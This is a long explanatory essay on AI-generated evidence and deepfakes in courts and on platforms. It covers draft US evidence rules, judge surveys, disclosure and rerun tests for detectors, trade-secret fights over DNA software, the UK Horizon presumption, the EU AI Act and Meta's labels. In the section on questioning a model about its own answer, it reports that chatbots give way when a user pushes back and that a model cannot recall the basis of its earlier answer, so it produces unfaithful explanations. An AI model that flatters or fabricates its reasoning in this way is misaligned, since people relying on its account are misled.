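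A detector with a fixed version number does not learn from the files people run through it. The department's claim that nobody can perfectly replicate a machine-learning output because the machine keeps learning is therefore wrong for most detectors. A detector's explanations may still vary from run to run, but repeat runs can measure that variation.

Public defenders think they already face this problem. Owens, the federal defender from Idaho, said at the May meeting that a copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but if an officer feeds that copy into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, the result is an opinion and should meet the standard for one. This distinction is also useful for separating a video file's metadata from a paragraph that interprets it.

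The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supports a rule but wants it to require an expert every time. It objects to police officers introducing a tool's results by testifying that they used it as trained, when they do not know how it works. It argues that documents are no substitute for an expert, because they often come from the company that sells the tool and cannot be cross-examined. The Innocence Project agrees that an expert should always be required and would also write its reliability factors into a separate rule. Capra objects that the same software would then be tested differently depending on whether an expert relied on it, so a judge could exclude it under one rule and admit it under the other. He also shows that each of the Project's factors fits somewhere in Rule 702.

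Trial lawyers were divided over the published rule. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI output often fills the role of an expert. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed it, and the American Board of Trial Advocates called it premature and worried about the cost. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman strongly supported it. They do not expect a separate reliability hearing in every case, because judges can order early disclosure and decide any challenge before trial.

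The frequency of the problem is disputed. A witness whose testimony appears in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to offer generative AI conclusions without an expert. Capra's examples do not quite contradict this finding. *Gafford* involved an AirTag, which is probably not artificial intelligence under the redraft's own definition. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a man sued the St. Louis police after a mistaken face recognition match led to his arrest, but the claim the court allowed to proceed concerned how the department trained its officers, not evidence at a trial. Still, as Owens pointed out, a search of opinions misses rulings that judges never wrote up.

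### A ban, or hearsay law

Three lawyers named Redgrave proposed a simpler rule, under which AI output could never serve as expert testimony, but a human expert could rely on it after showing that it was reliable. Roth found a flaw in the proposal's definition of an AI system as something that nobody can cross-examine. A chatbot will answer any question put to it, so a lawyer could argue that the ban doesn't cover Grok.

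Typing questions to a chatbot is a poor substitute for cross-examination, as the judge's exchange with Copilot in *Weber* showed. Unlike a chatbot, a human expert who lies on the stand risks prosecution for perjury.

Bellin thinks the existing rules mostly work because experts must already show that their AI tools are reliable, and courts can deal with forgeries. The article, as titled on Legal Theory Blog, offers a "Hearsay Solution" to close the gap for witnesses without expertise. The committee has been doubtful about this approach because the hearsay rule exists to secure cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

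That objection seems weaker than the committee thinks. The hearsay rule usually excludes a statement because the person who made it is not in court to answer questions, and an AI model never is. If courts treated a chatbot's conclusion as hearsay, a police officer could not tell a jury what ChatGPT concluded about a video, just as the officer usually can't repeat what a bystander concluded. An expert could still rely on the output if experts in the field reasonably do so. The news website in the earlier example could still use the chatbot's answer to show why its editors took a video down, because it would not be offering the answer as true.

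The approach would require a wider definition of hearsay, and a careless change could exclude routine computer records that courts now admit. The wider definition would also exclude accurate output unless it had an exception for well-tested systems, and that exception would need something like the reliability test in Rule 707.

### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

Rule 901(c) would govern the video itself, and could replace the low standard of Rule 901(a) with a higher one in two steps. A party claiming that the item was fabricated with generative AI would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. If the challenger only asserted that the item was a deepfake, the judge would not inquire further and the lower standard would apply.

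Capra told the committee that the draft would change the result in two of the cases described earlier. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a witness's knowledge of the speaker's voice would no longer be enough once the challenger had made a credible case of fabrication. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court excluded the videos. Under the draft, the county would have had to meet only the lower standard because there was no evidence of fabrication. New York has its own evidence rules, so that comparison is hypothetical.

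The draft note goes too far in warning that testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily satisfy the higher standard because the witness may mistake a deepfake for a real recording. That is a good reason to doubt somebody who recognises a face or a voice, but a much weaker reason to doubt the coworker in the warehouse case, who says she filmed the shove. She may be lying, or somebody may have altered the file after she sent it, but she is unlikely to be mistaken about whether the event took place.

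The draft covers only generative AI, and members disagreed about that limit. James Dever, who chairs the committee above this one, asked why the same steps should not apply to every alleged forgery. Furman answered that deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually powerful with juries. Capra feared that a wider rule would unsettle areas of law that work, such as proof of social media posts. Another member was not convinced that deepfakes differ much from older forgeries, which judges have long handled. That member also pointed out that offering fake evidence is already a crime.

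The note relies on existing powers to deal with the liar's dividend. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

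### Whether a chatbot's paragraph is enough for the first step

Suppose the warehouse company has no examiner. Its lawyer shows the video to a chatbot, receives a paragraph about the shadow under the supervisor's chin, and asks for an inquiry under Rule 901(c). If that paragraph is enough to justify the inquiry, the worker must prove to the judge that the video is genuine, and any party with access to a chatbot can impose the same burden on an opponent.

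The draft's wording allows this. A judge who asks whether evidence could support a finding normally assumes that the jury will believe it, and a jury that believed the paragraph would find the video fake. Furman raised a similar worry about a defendant who swears that he is not the person in a video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the evidence sufficient. But unlike a chatbot, the defendant knows whether he was there and can go to prison for lying about it.

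Rule 707 might not block the paragraph either. The redraft's title limits it to evidence "presented at trial", but judges would hold most Rule 901(c) inquiries before trial, when Rule 104(a) frees them from most of the evidence rules. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports both rules, asked the committee to combine them or clarify how they fit together, and this gap is a good reason to do so.

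Under the existing wording, a judge can reject the AI-written paragraph if no reasonable jury could believe it. Suppose one disputed video in ten is fake. A flag then needs a likelihood ratio above 9 to make fabrication more likely than not. The invented detector had a ratio of 18 on its original test files and 7 on reposted copies, so its verdict might be enough for a clean file but would not be for a file from a messaging app. A chatbot usually has no measured ratio, so a reasonable jury would have no basis for concluding that it is right.

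The company could still use the chatbot to find better evidence. If the chatbot's explanation mentions that a wall clock in the background has two minute hands, the lawyer can offer the still frame and leave the explanation out. Capra listed other signs that could meet the first step, such as which device the file came from and where it sits among genuine items. A party might also show that the person in the video was somewhere else that day.

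Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how anybody could make the first showing if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty. The draft protects least against the best fakes because they leave the least evidence of forgery. Accepting chatbot text would not solve this problem. Chatbots also miss most good fakes, so a lower threshold would mainly help people who challenge genuine videos.

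An AI-written explanation could also appear at the second step, where the proponent offers a report that the video is genuine because the skin texture and lighting look natural. Suppose the other evidence leaves the judge exactly undecided. The invented detector passes 65 of every 100 fakes and 95 of every 100 genuine videos when it checks reposted copies, so a pass lowers the chance that the video is fake from 50 to about 41 percent. That is technically enough, since the video is now more likely genuine than not, but most fakes would have received the same report. A judge who already leaned even moderately towards "fake" should not switch sides because of it. The coworker's phone, with the original file in its camera roll, would be much stronger evidence.

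### What federal judges reported

In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked all federal trial judges whether anyone had challenged a photo, video or recording before them as a deepfake. Forty-five percent replied, and 15 of those 931 judges said yes. In 2024 and 2025, ten of the 15 had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. Most of the challenges were in civil cases.

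These numbers count accusations, so they would include false ones and miss any deepfake that nobody noticed. The researchers could trace only four of the cases. In one, the court never ruled on the merits because the expert report was late, and another turned out to be about a zoomed-in clip. In the most serious, a Texas case, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The court record of that person's case shows only an unexplained dismissal, and the details emerged when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice.

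Among judges who had not met a challenge, 82 percent would require some initial showing before looking into one. They differed about how much.

| Lowest showing the judge would accept | Share of the 679 judges who described one |
|---|---|
| Some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit | 42% |
| An argument giving a reason for suspicion | 35% |
| Expert evidence | 3% |
| Sworn testimony | 3% |
| More proof from the proponent instead | 4% |

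The remaining judges said it would depend on the case, were unsure, or gave answers that fitted no category. The 35 percent matter most to a lawyer with a chatbot's explanation. One judge in that group wanted a reason to doubt the item "other than speculation", and a fluent paragraph about shadows can look like such a reason. Draft Rule 901(c) would require evidence, which is more than these judges asked for.

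Among judges who had never dealt with a challenge, 55 percent thought the authenticity rules should change, compared with 5 of the 15 who had. Fifteen judges are too few to support much of a conclusion, but those who had dealt with a challenge may have found it manageable under the present rules.

### Since May 2026

The committee decided on May 7 to question technical experts and trial lawyers before publishing either rule for comment. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called the delay dramatic. Furman had told members that even a rule published that summer could not take effect before December 1, 2028. On the same timetable, the earliest date is now December 2029.

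The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15 in Boston (PRIA, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*, 2026). It planned a panel of AI experts and another of litigators to consider Version Two of Rule 707 and draft Rule 901(c). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged participants to ask whether evidence that passes an admissibility test can still be tested properly at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The lack of such an expert is the main weakness of Version Two, and Version Three would remove it.

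The outlook for both rules is poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes an effort stalled by worries about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rule-making and the definition of AI, and reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. Bellin's abstract, posted on the day of the Boston meeting, already treats Rule 707 as a proposal that did not survive public comment. In the meantime, judges can borrow ideas from the drafts, such as ordering early notice of AI evidence or asking for a reason before holding a hearing on a deepfake claim. They cannot, however, apply the higher standard of Rule 901(c) to a challenged video until the rule changes.

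### The states and the European Union

Furman expects deepfakes to appear more often in state courts, for example in family cases, and many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones. The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) shows that members discussed their own versions of Rules 707 and 901 in January 2025, before the federal text opened for comment. Bellin reports that the states have not reached consensus.

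A 2025 Louisiana act requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This duty applies earlier than an admissibility rule does, but a lawyer might try to meet it by running a client's video through a chatbot and saving the reply that it looks genuine. Asking the client for the phone that recorded the video would be a better check and often a cheaper one.

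The European Union's AI Act regulates AI tools but leaves the admissibility of evidence to national courts. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended for use by police, or on their behalf, to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions, as well as systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law. A deepfake detector sold to police for checking evidence closely fits the first category. Once the high-risk duties apply, its provider will have to keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A defence lawyer in Europe could then rely on product regulation to ask for much of the disclosure sheet, while an American lawyer would depend on the judge.

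The classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, so a general chatbot that a litigant consults about a video would probably fall outside it. If a police force adopted the same chatbot for checking evidence, the force could take on the provider's duties, because the Act transfers them to anyone who turns a general system to a high-risk purpose. The Act's definition of AI is also wider in one respect than the one in the Rule 707 redraft, because it includes systems that generate "content" as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions. This leaves no room to argue that a chatbot falls outside the definition because it only produces text.

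## Challenging a machine's forensic opinion

The European rules bind the companies that sell these tools and the police forces that use them. Someone who must respond to an AI-written explanation in a hearing next month can't wait for a regulator to act. They need the material behind the text, a chance to rerun the software, and a human witness to question. Most court decisions on such requests concern DNA software and face recognition, not video.

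Suppose the company in the warehouse case sends the worker's lawyer only a printout with the 0.94 score and the paragraph about the shadow.

### What to ask for

The lawyer should ask for these items in this order, because each is hard to use without the ones before it.

1. The file that the company actually ran, and the earliest copy it holds. Comparing the two will reveal whether the software examined the worker's video or a cropped, recompressed version of it.
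2. The name and version of the software, the date, and whether the company used a website, an app or a developer channel. Without these, nobody can repeat the result.
3. The full prompt and settings, including earlier messages in the same conversation and any standing instructions that the product adds to the user's question. "List the signs that this video is fake" assumes the answer.
4. Every run on the video, including runs on other tools. If a model calls a video fake in three runs out of ten, someone who tries ten times has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one "fake" to print (1 − 0.7¹⁰).
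5. The score behind the text, the cut-off, and any map of the regions that influenced it. The lawyer needs to know whether software calculated the 0.94 or a language model simply wrote it.
6. The validation data for that version, with genuine and fake files counted separately, and enough detail to judge whether they resemble the exhibit.

An error disclosure sheet summarises much of this, but nobody can rerun a summary.

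The lawyer should send the request as soon as the text appears, and ask the company and the software vendor to preserve their logs. Mark Abramowitz, who represents plaintiffs in product liability cases, told the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that the deadline for naming experts is too late to learn of machine evidence (*Transcript of Proceedings*, 2026). In litigation over hair relaxers, he said, new databases kept surfacing until no time was left to investigate them. Christina Cambo, who defends insurers, told the committee she wanted parties to disclose a system's version, updates and architecture.

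### Running it again

The simplest test is to repeat the original run about 20 times without changing anything. On the invented disclosure sheet, the detector answered "fake" 17 times but mentioned the shadow in only nine of the 20 explanations. A lawyer who knows nothing about neural networks can ask the company's witness why, if the shadow is the reason, more than half of the explanations don't mention it.

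Rewording the prompt tests whether the question produced the answer. Suppose the company asked, "What signs show that this video is AI-generated?" and the model answered "fake" 17 times out of 20. The worker's lawyer asks a neutral question, "Is this video genuine or AI-generated?", and gets "fake" 11 times out of 20. When the lawyer asks for signs that the video is genuine, the model answers "fake" four times out of 20. The video is the same each time, so most of the drop from 17 to 4 comes from the wording. If the answers did not change with the wording, this objection would fail, but the verdict could still be wrong.

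The challenger can cherry-pick too. The lawyer should write the wordings down before running any of them and keep every answer.

Testing genuine files from the same device is often the most revealing of these checks, and it needs no expertise. The coworker still has her phone, so she films 40 ordinary clips during a night shift, under the same lamps, and sends each through the same messaging app as many times as the disputed video. The detector flags 12 of the 40, or 30 percent. In the examiner's night test, it caught 30 percent of the fakes. The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore about 1, so a flag on this phone's footage is not evidence either way. With only 40 clips, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 47 percent, which puts the ratio between roughly 0.6 and 1.8, and even 1.8 would be weak evidence.

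If eight of the 12 explanations also mention a shadow under a chin, the shadow probably comes from the warehouse lamps. The company will object that the coworker chose clips likely to fool the software, so someone without a stake should choose the scenes before anyone sees a result. The test may also hurt the worker. If the detector flagged none of the 40 clips, its false-positive rate on such footage would probably be below 7 percent, and the flag on the disputed video would count for more. Either way, the test measures only how much weight a flag deserves, so it can't show that the disputed video is genuine.

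### Asking the model about its own answer

A lawyer who asks a model "Why did you say the shadow was unnatural?" and reads the reply to the jury is presenting a second AI-written explanation, with the same doubts about whether it is faithful. The model cannot recall the calculation behind its first answer. It receives the earlier text, if that is still in the conversation, and generates a likely continuation. A later version of the model, or a new conversation, does not have the same starting point.

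Pressing the model does not help much either. Chatbots often back down when a user disagrees, so a reply like "You're right, the shadow is consistent with overhead lighting" may show only that the lawyer pushed. The lawyer could test this by pushing equally hard on several videos known to be fake. If the model also stops calling those videos fake, its retraction in the case is worthless as evidence. A judge should also give little weight to the model answering yes when the company asks whether it is sure.

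Cross-examination works because a witness has knowledge, must stay for questioning, and can be punished for lying. The person who typed the prompt meets that description. A lawyer can ask how many times they ran it, what the other answers said, who chose this copy of the video, and whether they tried the prompt on a video they knew was real. The person can answer from memory and records, and the lawyer can check those answers against the logs.

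### Source code and trade secrets

When a private company owns the software, requests for the material behind an opinion usually draw a claim of trade secrecy. Courts have addressed this dispute most fully in cases involving programs that interpret mixed DNA.

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The laboratory could not interpret the DNA on the guns by ordinary methods, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele separates mixed DNA mathematically and calculates a likelihood ratio. The result linked the defendant, Corey Pickett, to a revolver. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the prosecution at a hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's source code and development records.

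Perlin answered that the code was a trade secret in a competitive market and that the defence did not need it. He estimated that a person would take eight and a half years to read its roughly 170,000 lines. The company offered to let an expert inspect the code on a company computer, under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes. The expert would automatically owe $1,000,000 for any breach. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, doubted that anyone would sign such an agreement. The trial judge refused the defence request.

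In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. The judges wrote that intellectual property law exists to stop competitors from stealing commercial information and "was never meant to justify concealing relevant information" from parties to a prosecution. They ordered access to the code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and punishes leaks. A defendant must first show a particular need for access. The judge weighs whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how well a protective order can protect the company, and anything peculiar to the case.

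The court gave great weight to earlier code inspections. New York City's own DNA program, FST, had contributed to thousands of prosecutions before a federal judge ordered disclosure of its code. Adams found that the code did not implement the method in the program's validation studies. Two software experts, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the court that an undisclosed function in it tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The city stopped using FST. Heimdahl and Matthews also reported at least 13 coding faults in a rival program, STRmix, one of which affected 60 criminal cases and required new likelihood ratios in 24. The program's makers replied that some of what the briefs said about it was incorrect (STRmix, 2021). Inspection of a breathalyser's code in an earlier New Jersey case had also found significant errors.

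These inspections did not end the use of such software. In March 2025, after a hearing, another New Jersey judge refused to exclude results from two versions of STRmix, according to the New Jersey Superior Court's order in *State v. Caneiro* (2025). Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele and nine appeals that upheld them. *Pickett* concerned access and did not decide whether the program is reliable.

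The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a different view of the code in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026). TrueAllele had calculated that the DNA on a gun was 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed to it than if a random person had. The court held that the government only had to show that the method could be tested, and that the defence already had the means to test it: the algorithm, a log of code changes and bug fixes, a computer running the program, and about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory. It declined to allow "a fishing expedition through TrueAllele's source code".

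Some of the evidence the court accepted was weaker than the opinion suggests. Cybergenetics had run the data through five unrelated programs, and the opinion describes their results as similar to TrueAllele's. The developer's account in Forensic Magazine, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, gives their likelihood ratios as about 1,700, 2,300, 111 million, 2.6 trillion and 17.2 trillion. All five favour the prosecution, but the highest is about ten billion times the lowest. A lawyer who hears that several deepfake detectors "agreed" should ask for the numbers. The government's expert also estimated the chance of a false match at one in 146 trillion. Nobody can have counted errors over that many comparisons, so the figure must be an extrapolation. The one measured rate in that part of the opinion, 0.005 percent, came from a study the expert himself had conducted with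 a state laboratory.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts were deciding different questions. The New Jersey judges considered what a defendant needs in order to examine novel software, under state rules that favour broad disclosure. They also had evidence that the version used in the case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. The Third Circuit considered whether a method met a federal reliability test, and said that other rules govern what prosecutors must disclose.

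For challenging an AI-written explanation, access to the working program is usually more useful than access to its code. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that no one can read like instructions, so a challenger will learn more from 20 reruns and 40 clips from the coworker's phone than from a week with the source files. The code can still matter where it prepares the input. Anybody reading Skyra's code could have seen that it wrote the time beside each video frame, which accounted for much of its success on five-second clips. A focused request would therefore cover how the software crops, resizes and labels a file, what instructions it adds, and what changed between the tested version and the one in the case.

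Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman argue that a protective order is usually enough to answer the trade-secret objection. Civil courts have long handled valuable secrets this way. In *Pickett*, the prosecutor told the trial judge that the State needed only suitable conditions, and the Attorney General's lawyer conceded on appeal that disclosure would not prejudice the State. The dispute was about the conditions. An order should let the expert search the code, take screenshots for a sealed report and consult colleagues who accept the same terms, while excluding anyone with a stake in a competing product. If a vendor refuses those terms, the judge can protect the secret by keeping the vendor's output out of the case.

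### Face recognition and the thirteen items

Police investigating a robbery identified Francisco Arteaga through a face recognition search. He said he had an alibi, but the friend who could have confirmed it died of COVID-19. His lawyers requested thirteen items, much the same as those listed above, including the software's name, version and source code, its error rates, the original search photo and every edited copy, the full list of candidates with their ranks, the details of the database, and the analyst's notes and qualifications.

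The trial judge refused the request in May 2022. In June 2023, the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered prosecutors in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) to hand over all thirteen items. An expert's declaration had explained why the reliability of the match could not be judged without them. "Defendant must have the tools to impeach the State's case," the judges wrote, as quoted by the New Jersey State Bar Foundation. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) reports that a judge had ordered Arteaga held in jail until trial, so he spent more than a year there before the request succeeded.

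Tybear Miles's lawyer copied Arteaga's thirteen items word for word. In 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court objected to treating them as a checklist, since Arteaga had shown why he needed each one. Miles's lawyer conceded at argument that he did not know how helpful the source code would be. The court still required the software's name, maker, version, published error rates, database and operator, along with the search photo, any edits and the matches. It said this basic information will be the minimum in most cases. Prosecutors did not plan to use the search at trial, but the court ordered disclosure because the results might undermine the witnesses' identifications, expose a careless investigation or point to somebody else.

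A lawyer facing an AI-written explanation should therefore give a reason for requesting each item, as the list above does, and ask for the basic ones even if the other side says it used the chatbot only to decide where to look. New Jersey's disclosure rules are unusually generous, and courts elsewhere may not follow.

### The right to confront a witness

The US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The right covers "testimonial" statements, roughly those made to create evidence for a prosecution. It does not apply in civil cases, so the warehouse worker could not use it.

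In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an analyst testified about drug tests using the notes of the colleague who had run them. The Supreme Court held that when an expert passes on an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and the statements support it only if they are true, the jury is receiving them as true. If the statements are also testimonial, the defendant is entitled to question the person who made them. The Court left the Arizona courts to decide whether the statements in *Smith* were testimonial. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that many lower courts now read *Smith* as barring experts from relying on a testimonial report at all, which conflicts with Rule 703, the federal rule that lets experts rely on material the jury could not see.

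*Smith* applies easily to the people who operate a detector. Suppose a police technician chooses which copy of a video to test, writes the prompt, notes the results and then changes jobs. If a supervisor repeats those notes on the stand, the defence should object.

Courts have not settled whether a machine's own output can be testimonial. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the right to confront witnesses did not cover raw data from laboratory machines, because the data were not statements by any person. In 2019, a New York appeals court treated TrueAllele's report as testimonial but considered the statement to be that of Perlin, who had written the program and had been available for questioning. In *Pickett*, the judges left the issue for trial.

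An AI-written explanation fits neither approach well. It is more like a report than a temperature reading, because an officer asks for it with a prosecution in mind and chooses which answer to keep. That is a good argument for calling it testimonial. But no programmer wrote the sentence about the shadow, and an engineer from the developer could describe the training without knowing why the model produced that sentence. If a court did find the text testimonial, there might be no witness whose appearance would satisfy the Constitution, in which case the court would have to exclude the text. Judges who dislike that result may prefer to hold that a machine makes no statements. Until the Supreme Court decides, the safest course for a defendant is to raise the constitutional objection alongside the reliability one, early enough to preserve it for appeal.

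### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English law shows what can happen when the burden falls on the person challenging the machine. From 1999 the British Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu. When Horizon reported missing money, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Faults in the software had caused it to report shortfalls that did not exist. Dillon, in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of wrongful convictions at more than 900.

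Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the party offering computer evidence to show that the machine had been operating properly, but a 1999 Act repealed it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that defendants can now rebut the presumption only with evidence they are unlikely to get without access to the system. An accused subpostmaster, for example, had to find a fault in software that only the accuser and its supplier could inspect.

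The presumption was only one cause of the wrongful convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. A prosecutor could hide known bugs under any rule, but a duty to prove that Horizon was reliable would have made the Post Office produce records that defendants struggled to get.

Reform has moved slowly. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. The government worried that making prosecutors prove every device works could slow trials, according to National Technology's *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, and thought the law might need to separate text messages and social media posts from evidence that software generates.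 In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked the House of Lords to restore section 69, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. One peer complained in Hansard that the law holds computer evidence to be reliable "even though we know that it often is not". The legal reform group JUSTICE supported the change in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), partly because of AI and deepfakes. A minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", reports GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. The presumption was still in place on 10 March 2026.

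Restoring section 69 would not be enough for AI-written explanations. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a team of academics who study AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both the old section and the presumption are outdated for systems that produce probabilities. Both concern whether the computer was working correctly. A Horizon terminal that reported a false shortfall was malfunctioning, but a language model that writes a false paragraph about a shadow may be working as intended, because its developers built it to generate likely text. Proof that the computer was working properly would therefore not show that its explanation was accurate. A better law would require the prosecution to show how often the output is wrong on files like the exhibit, while leaving ordinary phone records under a lighter rule.

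### Who can afford to object

Disclosure helps only people who can use it. According to a summary of the submission from PROBabLE Futures, the same academics warned the ministry that reform will not work unless the people it affects have adequate resources. Under the New Jersey test, a defendant usually needs an expert's declaration to show why the proprietary material is necessary, but the expert needs that material to say anything definite. A defendant with no money for an expert may never get past this first step.

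Sharing expert evidence helps defendants. New Jersey's public defender gave the Supreme Court the expert report from Arteaga's case when the court heard Miles's, and defence groups could build a common file of reruns and test results for each widely used detector. US courts must sometimes pay for an expert when a poor defendant's case depends on one, but a civil party like the warehouse worker has no such general right. In civil cases, the fairest remedy is for the judge to make the party offering the machine opinion supply a working copy of the same version of the detector at its own expense. The worker could then test it on 40 clips filmed in an evening.

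Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They make the request to the organisation that used the system, such as a police force, not to the vendor. The right covers police tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence, though EU or national law can make exceptions.

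Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with the Act's other general provisions. A later amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems of this type, including the rules that classify them, until 2 December 2027. Since the Article 86 right depends on a system being high-risk, a police force could argue that nobody can enforce it before then.

The right is also narrower than the request list. It does not expressly entitle anyone to the prompt, the discarded runs or the validation data. It applies to a decision by the organisation using the system, so it may not cover a court that merely hears the output as evidence. If a police force responds by sending the model's paragraph about the shadow, the recipient should reply that the paragraph describes the video, while Article 86 requires an explanation of the software's role in the decision. The recipient should also ask for the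 score, the cut-off and the name of the officer who acted on them.

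## Using AI explanations in platform moderation

In court, the person facing an AI-written explanation usually sees it before the judge rules, while on a social media platform any objection usually comes after the decision.

A judge considers one video with both parties present, while a platform receives millions of uploads, can spend little time on each, and may never hear from the uploader. A platform also has more options than a judge, since it can label a post, recommend it to fewer people, remove it or restore it later. Because it can withdraw a label within minutes, it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict. But a video of an air strike that is removed and restored a week later does not get the audience it would have had on the day.

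### A million uploads

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, 5,000 of them fake, and can choose between two hypothetical detectors. The sensitive one has the same error rates as the detector on the disclosure sheet. The cautious one misses more fakes but rarely flags a genuine post.

| | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 4,500 (90%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| Fakes missed | 500 | 2,000 |
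| Genuine posts flagged | 49,750 (5%) | 995 (0.1%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 75% |
| Staff time at two minutes a flag | about 1,800 hours | about 130 hours |

When one disputed video in ten was fake, two in three of the sensitive detector's flags were right. Here only one upload in 200 is fake, so only one flag in 12 is right. A platform that removed everything it flagged would delete 11 genuine posts for every fake.

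Written explanations make these errors look better supported. At the speeds that Apostolidis and his coauthors measured, one machine could score all the uploads in about 42 hours but would need 44 days to explain every score. So a platform would probably explain only the flagged posts, which would take about 57 hours with the sensitive detector. Of those 54,250 explanations, 49,750 would give reasons for calling a genuine post fake.

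The cautious detector is better than any in the field test by Liu and colleagues, where none caught more than 15 percent of fake videos at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine ones. With a detector that caught 15 percent at that cut-off, a platform would flag 750 fakes and 9,950 genuine posts. Only 7 percent of its flags would be right, which is far too few to justify automatic removal.

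Staff can still use a weak detector to decide what to look at first. Suppose 2 percent of the sensitive detector's flagged posts have passed 10,000 views. That leaves 1,085 posts, which a team could check in about 180 hours at ten minutes each. Ten minutes is often long enough to search for an earlier copy or a second camera angle, either of which would be more informative to a moderator than the detector's written explanation.

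### What triggers a label

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses three labels for manipulated media. The most detailed public account of how they work is in the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). Meta created the Board to review its moderation and must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its wider recommendations.

| Label | Trigger | Who applies it |
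|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Metadata marking a still image as AI-made, or the uploader's own disclosure | Software |
| High Risk | Reliable signs of digital alteration, and a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | Meta's policy staff |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that someone used AI | Meta's policy staff |

Meta can apply the AI Info label automatically only to still images. For video and audio, it relies on uploaders to disclose AI use, which someone passing off a fake as war footage will not do. Anyone can also strip the metadata from a still image before posting it.

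None of the labels automatically reduces a post's reach. Someone who tries to share a post with a High Risk label may see a pop-up, whose wording depends on whether AI was involved. Outside the United States, independent fact-checkers can rate a post "false" or "altered", which can reduce its reach. Meta's software chooses many of the posts that go to fact-checkers, and some of its systems limit a post's reach while it waits for review.

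In 2024, TikTok began reading Content Credentials to label some uploads automatically, and YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic synthetic material.

A detector's written reasons can indirectly influence Meta's labels. When Meta's staff decide whether a post is AI-made, they may rely on a news organisation or fact-checker that gives a technical basis for its conclusion, such as a detection model or a forensic expert's opinion. A news article that quotes a chatbot's paragraph about odd shadows could appear to provide such a basis. Before relying on the article, staff should find out whether a tested detector produced the result or a language model only wrote the text.

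### Genuine photographs labelled "Made with AI"

Meta's first automatic label read "Made with AI". In the spring of 2024, photographers found it on their real photos. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, suspected that cropping a photo in Adobe's software and flattening it before saving had triggered the label. Meta explained that retouching tools could add the same metadata as an image generator, and in July 2024 it changed the label to "AI info". That September, it moved the label on pictures that people had only edited with AI into a menu, but kept it visible on pictures that AI had generated.

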